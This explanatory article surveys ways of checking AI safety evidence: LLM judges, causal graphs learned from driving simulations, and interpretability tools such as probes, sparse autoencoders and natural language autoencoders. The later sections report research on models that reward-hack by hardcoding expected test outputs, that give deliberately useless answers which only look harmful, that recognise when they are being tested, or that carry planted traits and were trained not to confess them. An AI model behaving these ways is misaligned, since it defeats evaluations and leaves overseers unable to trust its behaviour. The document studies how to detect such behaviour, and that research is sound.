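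A more accurate judge can save more human labels. If its error rate is ε times the model's, the maximum gain is 2/ε. For example, if the model is harmful 1% of the time and the judge is wrong 0.1% of the time, ε is 0.1 and the maximum gain is 20.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gain on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the judge's own answer to each question replaced the official one. The gain exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots, the gain stayed below two for all of them. It also stayed below two on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

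Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, raising the gain to slightly more than two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model that was 5% less accurate. These measurements come from old models, and current judges could do better on the same tests. The theorem depends only on how the judge's mistakes compare with the subject model's failures, not on the generation of models.

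Dorner and colleagues point out some ways round the limit. Judging may be much easier than doing the task. For example, a judge may be able to recognise working instructions for a weapon that it could not have written. People can also choose which answers to label instead of sampling at random. In the earlier example, reading every flagged answer gave an interval about a third as wide as the one from 600 random labels. Sampling separately by topic helped less on MMLU. When Claude judged GPT-4, the gain within a topic exceeded a factor of two in only 6 of 57 topics.

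### Methods that put bounds on the judge's errors

The theorem also doesn't cover methods that accept a small bias in return for less random error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. It needs only plausible ranges for the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. It then looks for the combination of harmful rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that best explains all the human and judge labels, keeping the last two within their ranges. These limits stop the estimate from drifting to implausible values when there are few labels.

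The ranges come from the human-labeled sample, so the method needs no outside information. For example, if the judge caught eight of ten harmful answers, the method would rule out a sensitivity of 0.3. A range that is too narrow introduces bias, while one that is too wide has little effect.

Researchers used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge to estimate how often Alpaca-7B, an old open model, gave unsafe answers in SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. Their method's mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence cut the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. An unbiased method would need about 10% and 40% more human labels, respectively, to achieve these reductions.

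Shen and colleagues also found that when failures are rare, a wrong bound on the judge's false-alarm rate distorts the result much more than a wrong bound on its sensitivity. At a true failure rate of 2.6%, each percentage point of error in the false-alarm bound matters about 37 times as much. Their mathematical analysis covers fixed values for the two rates, so the evidence for using ranges estimated from the same labels comes from experiments. A developer could save labels by taking the ranges from an earlier test, but the result would then depend on the judge making the same kinds of errors on the new model.

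## Causal graphs learned from driving simulations

Learning algorithms also produce safety evidence other than labels. Some researchers who test self-driving cars run an algorithm on the logs of simulated drives to learn a diagram called a *causal graph*. In this diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, even if everything else in the diagram stayed the same. The arrows never form a loop.

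A safety engineer wants a causal graph because it shows which change would have prevented a collision. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why prediction isn't enough. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but a safety argument needs evidence of what happens to the car when visibility gets worse.

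Checking a learned causal graph is harder than checking a judge, because people can label a sample of answers to compare with the judge's, but the true graph of a real system is usually unknown.

### Why a correlation can mislead an engineer

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, give an example with invented data. They work at the car supplier Bosch, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and a Fraunhofer institute. In their example, a camera system misses 5.5% of objects. The weather affects both how bright the objects are and how often the system misses them. The rates below follow from the probabilities in the paper:

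| Brightness of the object | Misses among objects that happen to have this brightness | Misses if an engineer gave every object this brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Bright objects seem to be the easiest to detect, but only because most of them appear in sunshine, when the camera does well anyway. The last column removes this advantage by keeping the weather at its usual mix of 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow. For high brightness, the miss rates in the three kinds of weather are 4%, 8% and 10.5%, so the calculation is:

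0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

An engineer who relied on the correlation would add software that brightens the images, and the miss rate would rise from 5.5% to 5.66%. Software that moves images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. To choose correctly, the engineer has to know that weather affects both variables, which the causal graph shows.

### How the PC algorithm builds a graph

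Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published one of the standard methods in 1991, and it is called PC after their first names. It works in five steps:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Test each linked pair for independence, and delete the link if the two variables seem unrelated.
3. Test the remaining pairs again while holding one other variable constant, then two, and so on. Delete a link if the pair becomes independent, and record which variables were held constant.
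4. Look for two variables that have no link to each other but are both linked to a third. If the third was not among the variables held constant when their link disappeared, point both arrows at it.
5. Add any arrows that follow from these, for example because the opposite direction would create a loop. Leave the other links without a direction.

Step 4 works because two independent causes of the same effect become dependent when that effect is held constant. Suppose that rain and hard braking by the car ahead are unrelated, but both reduce the gap between the cars. Among drives with a very small gap, the dry ones are then more likely than the rainy ones to have involved hard braking.

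In an invented example, an engineer runs 200 simulated drives and records the amount of rain, the delay before the system detects the car ahead, and the smallest gap to that car in each one. The correlation is 0.50 between rain and delay, −0.60 between delay and gap, and −0.411 between rain and gap. These are far enough from zero that step 2 keeps all three links.

In step 3, PC checks whether rain and gap are still related when the delay is held constant. It uses the partial correlation:

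(−0.411 − 0.50 × (−0.60)) / √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = −0.16

To test whether this differs from zero, PC converts its size into a statistic, where n is the number of drives and k the number of variables held constant:

√(n − k − 3) × ½ ln((1 + 0.16) / (1 − 0.16)) = 14 × 0.161 = 2.26

If there were no direct link, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 2.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.024). The other two links easily pass the same test. Whether the link between rain and gap survives depends on the threshold that the engineer chose:

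| Threshold | Direct link between rain and gap | Predicted benefit of detecting cars as fast in rain as in dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Stays | Removes about 64% of rain's effect on the gap |
| 0.01 | Deleted | Removes all of rain's effect on the gap |

The direct link could represent longer braking distances on a wet road. With a threshold of 0.01, the developer would conclude that a better sensor solves the problem of rain. With a threshold of 0.05, they would conclude from the same 200 drives that the car also needs to slow down. The safety conclusion depends on one setting, much as some HarmBench results depended on the wording of the judge's prompt.

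Deleting the link doesn't show that the direct effect is absent or small, because the 99% confidence interval for its strength runs from just below zero to 0.33. If the engineer ran 400 drives and found the same partial correlation, the statistic would be about 3.2, high enough to keep the link at either threshold.

PC also can't determine the direction of any of these links. Without a direct link between rain and gap, the data fit a chain from rain to delay to gap and the reversed chain equally well. The engineer has to add the fact that sensor delay doesn't cause rain.

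### What the algorithm assumes

Even with unlimited data, PC finds the right links only under certain assumptions. One is that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones. Another, called *faithfulness*, is that real effects never cancel out. If the car also drives more slowly in rain, for example, the lower speed could exactly offset the longer braking distance, and PC would delete a real link.

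*Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions behind 11 methods. None of them, including PC, allows for measurement error. Measurement error could explain the whole direct link in the rain example. If rain affected the gap only through the delay, and 27% of the variation in the recorded delay were measurement noise, the three correlations would be exactly the same. Holding the recorded delay constant would then not fully hold the real delay constant, so PC would be more likely to report a nonexistent direct link as the number of drives grew.

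### A test generator guided by learned graphs

In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tang, Cheng and colleagues used learned graphs to search for dangerous traffic situations. They tested Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a simulator. Their tool, Causal-Fuzzer, repeatedly changes the speeds and routes of surrounding vehicles and looks for cases where the car driven by Apollo collides or fails to reach its destination.

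Causal-Fuzzer describes each moment of a drive with 39 yes-or-no variables. The first 32 record whether another vehicle is in each of 32 areas around the car. Five more record whether the car is accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or holding its course. The last two record whether the car caused a collision and whether another vehicle caused one.

The tool then learns one graph per drive with LiNGAM (the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) instead of PC. LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise:

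variable = weight₁ × cause₁ + weight₂ × cause₂ + ... + noise

If the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, the data contain enough information to work out the direction of every arrow, whereas PC often can't determine them all. But the method also assumes continuous noise, and all 39 variables here are either 0 or 1. Successive moments of a drive are also not independent observations, since a vehicle in one area is likely to still be there a moment later. The arrows that lead to a collision are probably based on very few moments, because a drive is unlikely to contain many collisions.

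Causal-Fuzzer keeps a new drive for further alteration if the drive's graph contains a new combination of arrows. It also uses the graph to choose which vehicles to alter, usually favoring those with the largest estimated effect on the car. In one example, the estimated effect was 0.04 for a vehicle in the opposite lane and 0.73 for one in the adjacent lane, so the tool would mostly alter the vehicle in the adjacent lane.

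### How the researchers checked the graphs

Tang and colleagues checked 200 graphs, one for each of 200 drives, with DoWhy, a software package from Microsoft:

| Check | Mean result | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test of the structure | p = 0.001 | Below 0.05, so the graph represents the data |
| Conditional independence test | p = 0.001 | Below 0.05, so the graph represents the data |
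| Difference between generated and observed distributions (KL divergence) | 1.423 | The graph captures how the data arose |
| Mean squared error of predictions | 0.112 | The graph captures how the data arose |
| Adding a random common cause | p = 0.918 | Above 0.05, so the estimated effects are robust |
| Removing a random part of the data | p = 0.869 | Above 0.05, so the estimated effects are robust |

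A permutation test of this kind compares the graph with versions whose variable names have been shuffled. A low p-value means that the graph fits better than nearly all of these, a low standard that a graph with several wrong arrows could easily meet. The independence test result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't explain which relationships it tested. Where a graph implies that two variables are independent, a low p-value would normally count against the graph.

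The paper also gives no reference value for the two measures of fit. If the variables were still coded as 0 and 1, always guessing the average of a variable that is 1 about 13% of the time would give an error of 0.112. Most areas around a car are empty at any moment, so the graphs may not predict much better than a constant guess.

The last two checks are *refutation tests*, which alter the data in a way that shouldn't matter and measure whether the estimated effect changes. They can expose an unstable estimate, but they can miss a wrong one that is stable. In Gansch and colleagues' example, an engineer could delete a tenth of the data or add a column of random numbers, and bright objects would still look easier to detect. The random numbers wouldn't change that result because, unlike the weather, they affect neither brightness nor misses.

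All of these checks use data from the same drives that produced the graphs. Tang and colleagues report no test on new drives, and no comparison between an effect that a graph predicted and the result of changing its cause. They show one collision in which the arrows match the scene. The car accelerated between a vehicle at its front right and another at its rear right, and the graph linked these three facts to a collision caused by another vehicle. One example is too few to show how often the arrows match the scene.

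### What the tests gained

The search itself worked well. The table shows averages over four traffic situations, with two ten-hour runs of each method in each situation:

| Method | Violations found | Combinations of arrows from scene to action | Combinations that also lead to a violation | Drives needed to find the first violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 7.5 | 111.1 | 5.6 | 78.8 |
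| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 132.6 | 6.8 | 93.4 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 150.1 | 5.5 | 71.5 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 183.3 | 12.9 | 32.1 |

Causal-Fuzzer found more than twice as many violations as the next best method. When Tang and colleagues had it choose vehicles at random instead, the number fell from 98.4 to 52.6. The estimated effects therefore seem to help identify which vehicles matter, even if some arrows in the causal graph are wrong. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only two runs per situation. In the lane-changing situation, Causal-Fuzzer needed more drives than AV-Fuzzer to find its first violation (69 versus 27).

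The two middle columns are weaker evidence because they count arrows in the learned graphs. Causal-Fuzzer searches for new combinations of arrows, so it should score well on these counts whether or not the arrows reflect real causes. The paper's claimed 134% gain in the diversity of violations is also relative to DoppelTest. Relative to AV-Fuzzer, the best of the other methods on this measure, the gain is about 90%.

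The simulator detects collisions by measuring the distance between vehicles, so a wrong graph can only send the search to the wrong places, not create a false collision. The collisions therefore count as evidence of danger even if the graph is wrong, but the graph would have to be correct to support a claim that the tests had covered every causal route to a collision and found none left. Car safety standards similarly classify software tools by the harm an undetected error could do.

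### Default settings and missing links

In *Robustness of Algorithms for Causal Structure Learning to Hyperparameter Choice*, Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023) measured how much settings matter for eight algorithms, including PC and LiNGAM. They generated data from known graphs with 10, 20 or 50 variables, so they could count the errors. They compared each algorithm's best and worst settings with its default settings and with the settings that did best on average.

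Default settings did nearly as well as the best ones, while the worst settings were often much worse. Even the best settings left many errors. On real data about 11 signalling molecules in human cells, the best earlier result that Machlanski and colleagues cite had 12 errors. The accepted graph has 17 links, so a graph with no links would have 17 errors. With suitable settings, most of the eight algorithms made fewer than 12 errors, and LiNGAM did so even with its worst settings.

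The type of error also depended on the settings. On small graphs with few links, badly chosen settings mostly added false links. Well-chosen settings removed nearly all of these, and the remaining errors were mostly missing links. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that a user can trust the links a well-tuned algorithm finds, but not the absence of a link. Missing links are the more dangerous error in a safety analysis because a missing link can be an overlooked route to a collision.

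PC's default threshold in these tests was 0.01, and the threshold that did best on average was 0.002. Either would delete the link between rain and gap in the example above. A setting that does well on average can therefore still give the wrong answer to the question a particular safety claim depends on.

LiNGAM requires a similar choice, because its weights are rarely exactly zero and the user has to decide which are too small to count. Machlanski and colleagues used a default cut-off of 0.3. Tang and colleagues don't list a cut-off among their settings. In one of their illustrations, an area has arrows with weights of 0.54, 0.09 and 0.11, and a cut-off of 0.3 would delete the last two. The choice of cut-off could considerably change Causal-Fuzzer's counts of arrow combinations.

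### Thirty-three ways to break the assumptions

A driving log is a time series, in which some causes act immediately and others after a delay. In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods for such data, including a simple baseline that only measures correlations. They broke 33 assumptions one at a time, for example by hiding a common cause, adding measurement noise or removing data. Each violation had five levels of severity, and the study took about 30 million runs.

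Their score divides the number of errors in a graph by the number of true links, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a graph without links. These are some of the averages over all violations:

| Method | Delayed effects | Immediate effects |
|---|---|---|
| VARLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM for time series | 0.408 | 0.692 |
| Dynotears, which searches for the best-fitting graph | 0.445 | 0.515 |
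| PCMCI+, a relative of PC | 0.539 | 0.998 |
| Correlation baseline | 0.582 | not tested |
| PCMCI, an earlier relative of PC | 0.601 | not tested |

For delayed effects, the best single method made about four errors for every ten true links, and PCMCI did slightly worse than the correlation baseline. Immediate effects were harder to find, partly because the data don't show which of two simultaneous events came first. The score of 0.998 for PCMCI+ is harsh because the method leaves these links without a direction, which the scoring counts as an error. Causal-Fuzzer's graphs are of this harder kind, since they connect events within the same moment. However, Stein and colleagues did not test Causal-Fuzzer's version of LiNGAM, so its error rate on driving data could be higher or lower.

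These scores are also optimistic because Stein and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the fewest errors for each graph, which requires knowing the true graph. But they deliberately included very severe violations, so the averages don't predict how well a method will do on a particular simulator.

VARLiNGAM's accuracy on delayed effects depended heavily on how far back the user told it to look for causes. Too short a period worsened its score from 0.408 to 0.784, while too long a period worsened it only to 0.429. An engineer who doesn't know how long a late detection takes to affect the gap should therefore allow for a long delay.

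Combining the methods helped a little. A simple average of their outputs scored 0.387 for delayed effects, and a weighted combination trained on extra simulated data scored 0.362. As with panels of judges, averaging can cancel the errors of individual methods, but it can't identify a cause that is missing from the data.

### Graphs drawn by experts

Gansch and colleagues suggest having experts draw the arrows and estimating the probabilities from data. They argue that experts are better placed to say what causes what, but that their probability estimates are prone to bias. The result is a *causal Bayesian network*, a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable.

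The main example is a car with two sensors and software that combines their outputs. Dense traffic can hide objects from the first sensor and makes the second less reliable. In the invented data, the combined system is 9.6 times as likely to miss an object in dense traffic as in light traffic. The network can also separate the two effects. Dense traffic raises the miss rate about 8.1-fold through its effect on the second sensor alone, but only 1.2-fold by hiding objects from the first. An engineer should therefore improve the second sensor first. A fault tree, the diagram that safety engineers traditionally use, assumes that its basic causes are independent, so it can't represent traffic that affects both sensors in this way.

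*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, University of York, 2026) proposes a broader model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model combines causal links, probabilities and formal rules that a computer can check. The paper illustrates it by analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements in driving examples.

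Experts can draw the wrong graph, and more data won't correct it, because the data only fill in the probabilities for the arrows the experts drew. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly argues that better calibration can't recover a hazard that a world model leaves out. If an expert forgot the weather in the camera example, the network would estimate a 4.76% miss rate for bright objects and recommend brighter images, however much data it had.

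Expert graphs still have an advantage in a safety argument because a reviewer can ask for the reason behind each arrow and each missing arrow, and an expert can answer by describing a physical mechanism. LiNGAM produces only a weight. Each approach can also be used to check the other, and Gansch and colleagues plan to use learning algorithms to verify parts of an expert's graph once they have real data. If the data show a strong relationship where the expert's graph implies none, the expert has probably missed something. Agreement between the data and the graph is weaker evidence that the graph is right, since a cause that the expert forgot may also be missing from the data.

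### Changing one thing in the simulator

A simulator allows a more direct check, because an engineer can change a cause and observe the effect. To test the direct link between rain and gap, the engineer could run each drive twice with the same traffic and detection delay, changing only the rain. If the gap shrinks by 1.5 metres on average, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 2.0 metres, rain has a direct effect in the simulator. If the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.1 metres, any average effect is probably too small to matter. Such a narrow interval around zero is much better evidence for leaving out an arrow than a test that failed to reach a threshold.

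The engineer has to set the delay rather than select drives with the same delay. Suppose heavy traffic slows detection and also reduces the gap, but nobody recorded the traffic. Rain also slows detection, so among drives with the same delay, the rainy ones will tend to have had lighter traffic. Rain will then seem less harmful than it is. Setting the delay removes this error because the delay no longer depends on traffic.

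In Apollo, detection and planning are separate modules, so a tester could wait a fixed time before sending the planner the position of the car ahead. This would be harder in a driving system that uses one neural network for everything from the sensors to the steering, because it has no separate detection step to control.

Interventions can also test a whole graph through its predictions. Gansch and colleagues' graph predicts a miss rate of 5.85% if an engineer makes every object bright, while a graph without the weather predicts 4.76%. The engineer could make 5,000 simulated objects bright, keep the usual mix of weather and count the misses. The standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points, small enough to tell the two predictions apart. Passive data alone can't show which prediction is right, because a graph without the weather can fit the recorded brightness and misses perfectly.

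With 39 variables, there are 1,482 possible arrows, so testing every one would take a lot of simulation. A developer can start with the arrows that the safety claim depends on, including any that must be absent for the claim to hold.

The result still applies only to the simulator. If its programmers left out the effect of water on tyre grip, changing the rain while holding the delay constant would show no direct effect, no matter how many drives the engineer ran. Someone would have to brake a real car on a wet track to find that error.

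## Tools that read a model's internal activity

An engineer can test a causal graph by changing the rain in a simulator. Researchers have even better access to a language model, because they can record and alter every number it computes, but finding out what those numbers mean is hard.

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces an *activation* for each token, a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, that later layers use. Researchers train other models to interpret these lists, hoping to learn things that a judge can't detect in the output, such as whether the model has identified a prompt as a likely test.

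### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + wₙhₙ

A probe uses a set of weights to compute a score from a model's internal activations. A score above a threshold counts as a detection of some property, such as cheating. One simple way to get the weights is to record activations from labeled examples of honest behaviour and cheating, then subtract the honest average from the cheating average.

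The probe may learn something else that separates the examples. Suppose, for illustration, that an activation has only two numbers. The first is high when the model cheats on a coding task, and the second is high when the task mentions tests. If only the cheating examples mention tests, their average might be (1, 2) and the honest average (0, 0). The weights are then 1 and 2, and a threshold halfway between the averages is 2.5. This probe separates its training examples but gets both of these new cases wrong:

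| New case | Activation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer, task mentions tests | (0, 2) | 4 | Cheating |
| Cheating answer, task doesn't mention tests | (1, 0) | 1 | Honest |

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what its author wanted. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the model's internal activity for the probe to measure. To check what the direction represented, the team looked for the internet texts that scored highest on it. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. This makes it less likely that the probe is just detecting some feature of code, but it doesn't show how often the probe is wrong.

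Goodfire also reports that its probes catch reward hacking that language models miss when they read the subject model's written reasoning. That comparison depends on which cases were labeled as reward hacking. Precision also depends on the base rate. Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the test, so a monitor that flagged every run would have a precision in the same range.

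### Answers that only look harmful

Probes may also correct judges that mistake useless answers for harmful ones. *Strategic dishonesty can undermine AI safety evaluations of frontier LLMs* (Panfilov et al., 2025) found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that look harmful but are subtly wrong or otherwise useless. Every output-based judge tested misclassified these answers as harmful, but linear probes could distinguish them from truly harmful ones. The behaviour varied unpredictably even within a family of models, and more capable models were better at producing such answers.

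Judges that count these answers as harmful make the subject model look less safe than it is. Whether this is an error depends on the definition of harm. HarmBench's classifier and the people in the audit of jailbreak judges both counted attempts as harmful even when they would fail in practice, so human labels of that kind would not have exposed the problem. A developer who wants to know whether attackers get usable help needs someone to check whether the instructions work.

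Panfilov and colleagues validated their probes on data where they could verify the outcome. They also used the probes for *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes. Both checks are better than asking another judge. But a probe that works on checkable questions could still fail on weapons instructions, where few people can safely verify the answer. Steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often something unrelated produces the same probe score.

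### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

A probe looks for one property that somebody chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead splits activations into many candidate features without labels. It converts an activation into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = (activation − reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of the features)

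The squared term adds up the errors over all the numbers in the activation. The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An activation of 4,000 numbers might become 60 active features out of 50,000.

The features start without names, so a person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "criticism of regulation". Users then treat high activity as a sign that the model is representing that concept. But the label can be wrong or too broad, and an important concept may have no feature of its own.

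A good score can mean little, because sparse autoencoders can also score well on untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models, and on versions of those models with random parameters. In many settings, the autoencoders for the random and trained networks got similar scores for how well they rebuilt the activations and how well automatic explanations fitted the features.

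A random network has learned nothing about regulation or deception, but it processes the same word consistently, so a feature might respond to one particular word and get an accurate label. That label would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned. A high score therefore can't establish that a trained model's features are meaningful, though the experiment doesn't show that they are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract the features are.

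### Translating activations into text

Newer tools describe an activation in sentences, and one kind answers questions about it. *LatentQA* trained a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. Researchers can write the answers when they know what the activation should contain, for example because they told the model being studied to talk about quantum mechanics.

The question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained tools of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6. Simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by 10%. When they asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one tool produced a fluent but made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable, which had nothing to do with the case.

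Their main method, the *natural language autoencoder*, needs no questions. It works as follows:

1. A copy of the subject model, called the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a description of it.
2. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

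The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

The score is 0 for a description that is no more useful than the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored 0.6 to 0.8.

About half of this came from a preliminary stage, which typically reached 0.3 to 0.4. In that stage, the two copies learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text but not the activations. It was told to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating another model's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

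Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains why a description of an activation is judged by how well a second trained model can reconstruct the activation from it. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. However, the two models could develop a private code that gives good reconstructions but misleads human readers. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the tools seem to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

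### False statements in the descriptions

A description can still contain false statements that barely worsen the reconstruction. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false statements about the input at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also reports that descriptions from such tools can be incomplete or wrong, and proposes a training method to reduce the problem.

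Statements about a text's general theme were correct more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single statement.

Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the judge for these results, extracting the statements and comparing them with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it generally reliable but say it sometimes miscategorises. More importantly, the comparison covers only statements about the input. A safety claim would usually depend on a statement such as "the model suspects a test", and there is no text to compare that with.

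The verbaliser can also introduce errors because it starts as a copy of the subject model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that it therefore shares the subject model's priors, and that current work doesn't separate the two. If developers trained a secret into the subject model, the secret may also be stored in the verbaliser's parameters, and the verbaliser may mention it even when the activation contains no trace of it.

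Where the clue came from might not matter to an auditor looking for the secret, but it matters a great deal to someone claiming that the model was thinking about the secret when it gave a particular answer. One control is to give the verbaliser activations from an ordinary version of the model. If it still mentions the secret, the information must have come from the verbaliser's own parameters. Using a decoder built from a different model would also help. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a small Qwen model decoded the activations of larger models better than tools built from those models did.

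### Changing what the model should believe

Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs, but they can change conditions that should affect them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for *evaluation awareness*, meaning that a model recognises it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript of Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a judge found it in the description for any of those tokens. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

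| What they changed | Expected effect on awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and capability tests instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% of real coding transcripts |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | Higher or lower | As expected on all six tests |
| More realistic wording of test prompts | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within the noise |

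On seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The pattern is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track something related to awareness. The 5% cut-off is less convincing because it relies on the 4% being a noise floor. That figure comes from two transcripts out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Both flagged transcripts were also conversations about designing evaluations, so the tool may have detected the topic.

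The method can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about being tested more often than the method detected awareness. Sampling is part of the reason. If 20 tokens in a 3,000-token response revealed the suspicion, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 28% of the time. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise using the results to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested.

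The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula in the prompt that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. This suggests the description captured something the model was using, but the experiment is fragile and didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

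### Models with planted traits

The main way to validate these tools is to plant a trait in a model and see whether an investigator using them can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted traits in models using either example conversations that showed the behaviour or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end, and a judge counted the run as a success if any of them matched the planted trait.

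With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any internal activity. It used another language model to write many varied texts for the subject model to continue. Tools that use internal activity, including sparse autoencoders and a question-answering activation reader, had mixed effects:

| How the model acquired and hid its trait | Average effect of adding an internal tool |
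|---|---|
| Documents, weaker secrecy training | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations, weaker secrecy training | Almost no change (about 34%) |
| Documents, stronger secrecy training | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations, stronger secrecy training | Success fell by 3.8 points |

On average, sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, but they helped in some cases. On one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation reader.

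An investigation can fail even when the tool finds signs of the trait. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent investigating the model kept asking generic questions. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features.

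The test also provides little information about false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted trait. It measures something like sensitivity but has no equivalent of specificity. An agent that knew the list of 14 traits could submit the same ten every time and succeed on 71% of the models without examining any of them. The real agent didn't have the list. Testing it on models with nothing planted would show how often it reports traits that aren't there. This can happen, since steering models towards honesty often made them admit to misbehaviour they didn't have. The steering also lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

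Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test with natural language autoencoders. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the model that scored its answers during training. The flaws came from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Agents with natural language autoencoders could identify this cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't help.

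The result has a few weaknesses. The verbaliser began as a copy of the planted model, so it already had implicit knowledge of the documents. A version trained on a later layer didn't mention the scoring model at all. The judge that decided which reports had succeeded was also partly fitted to the team's grades, because the team adjusted its rubric until its grades matched theirs on 22 reports.

### Planted and natural traits

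Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a trait changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activity, whereas a trait that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that succeeds on planted behaviours will succeed on natural ones.

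Some natural traits may instead be easier to find than the best-hidden ones in AuditBench, because ordinary developers don't train a model to conceal one particular quirk. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of model with a planted trait best resembles a future leading model, and recommend testing tools on many kinds.

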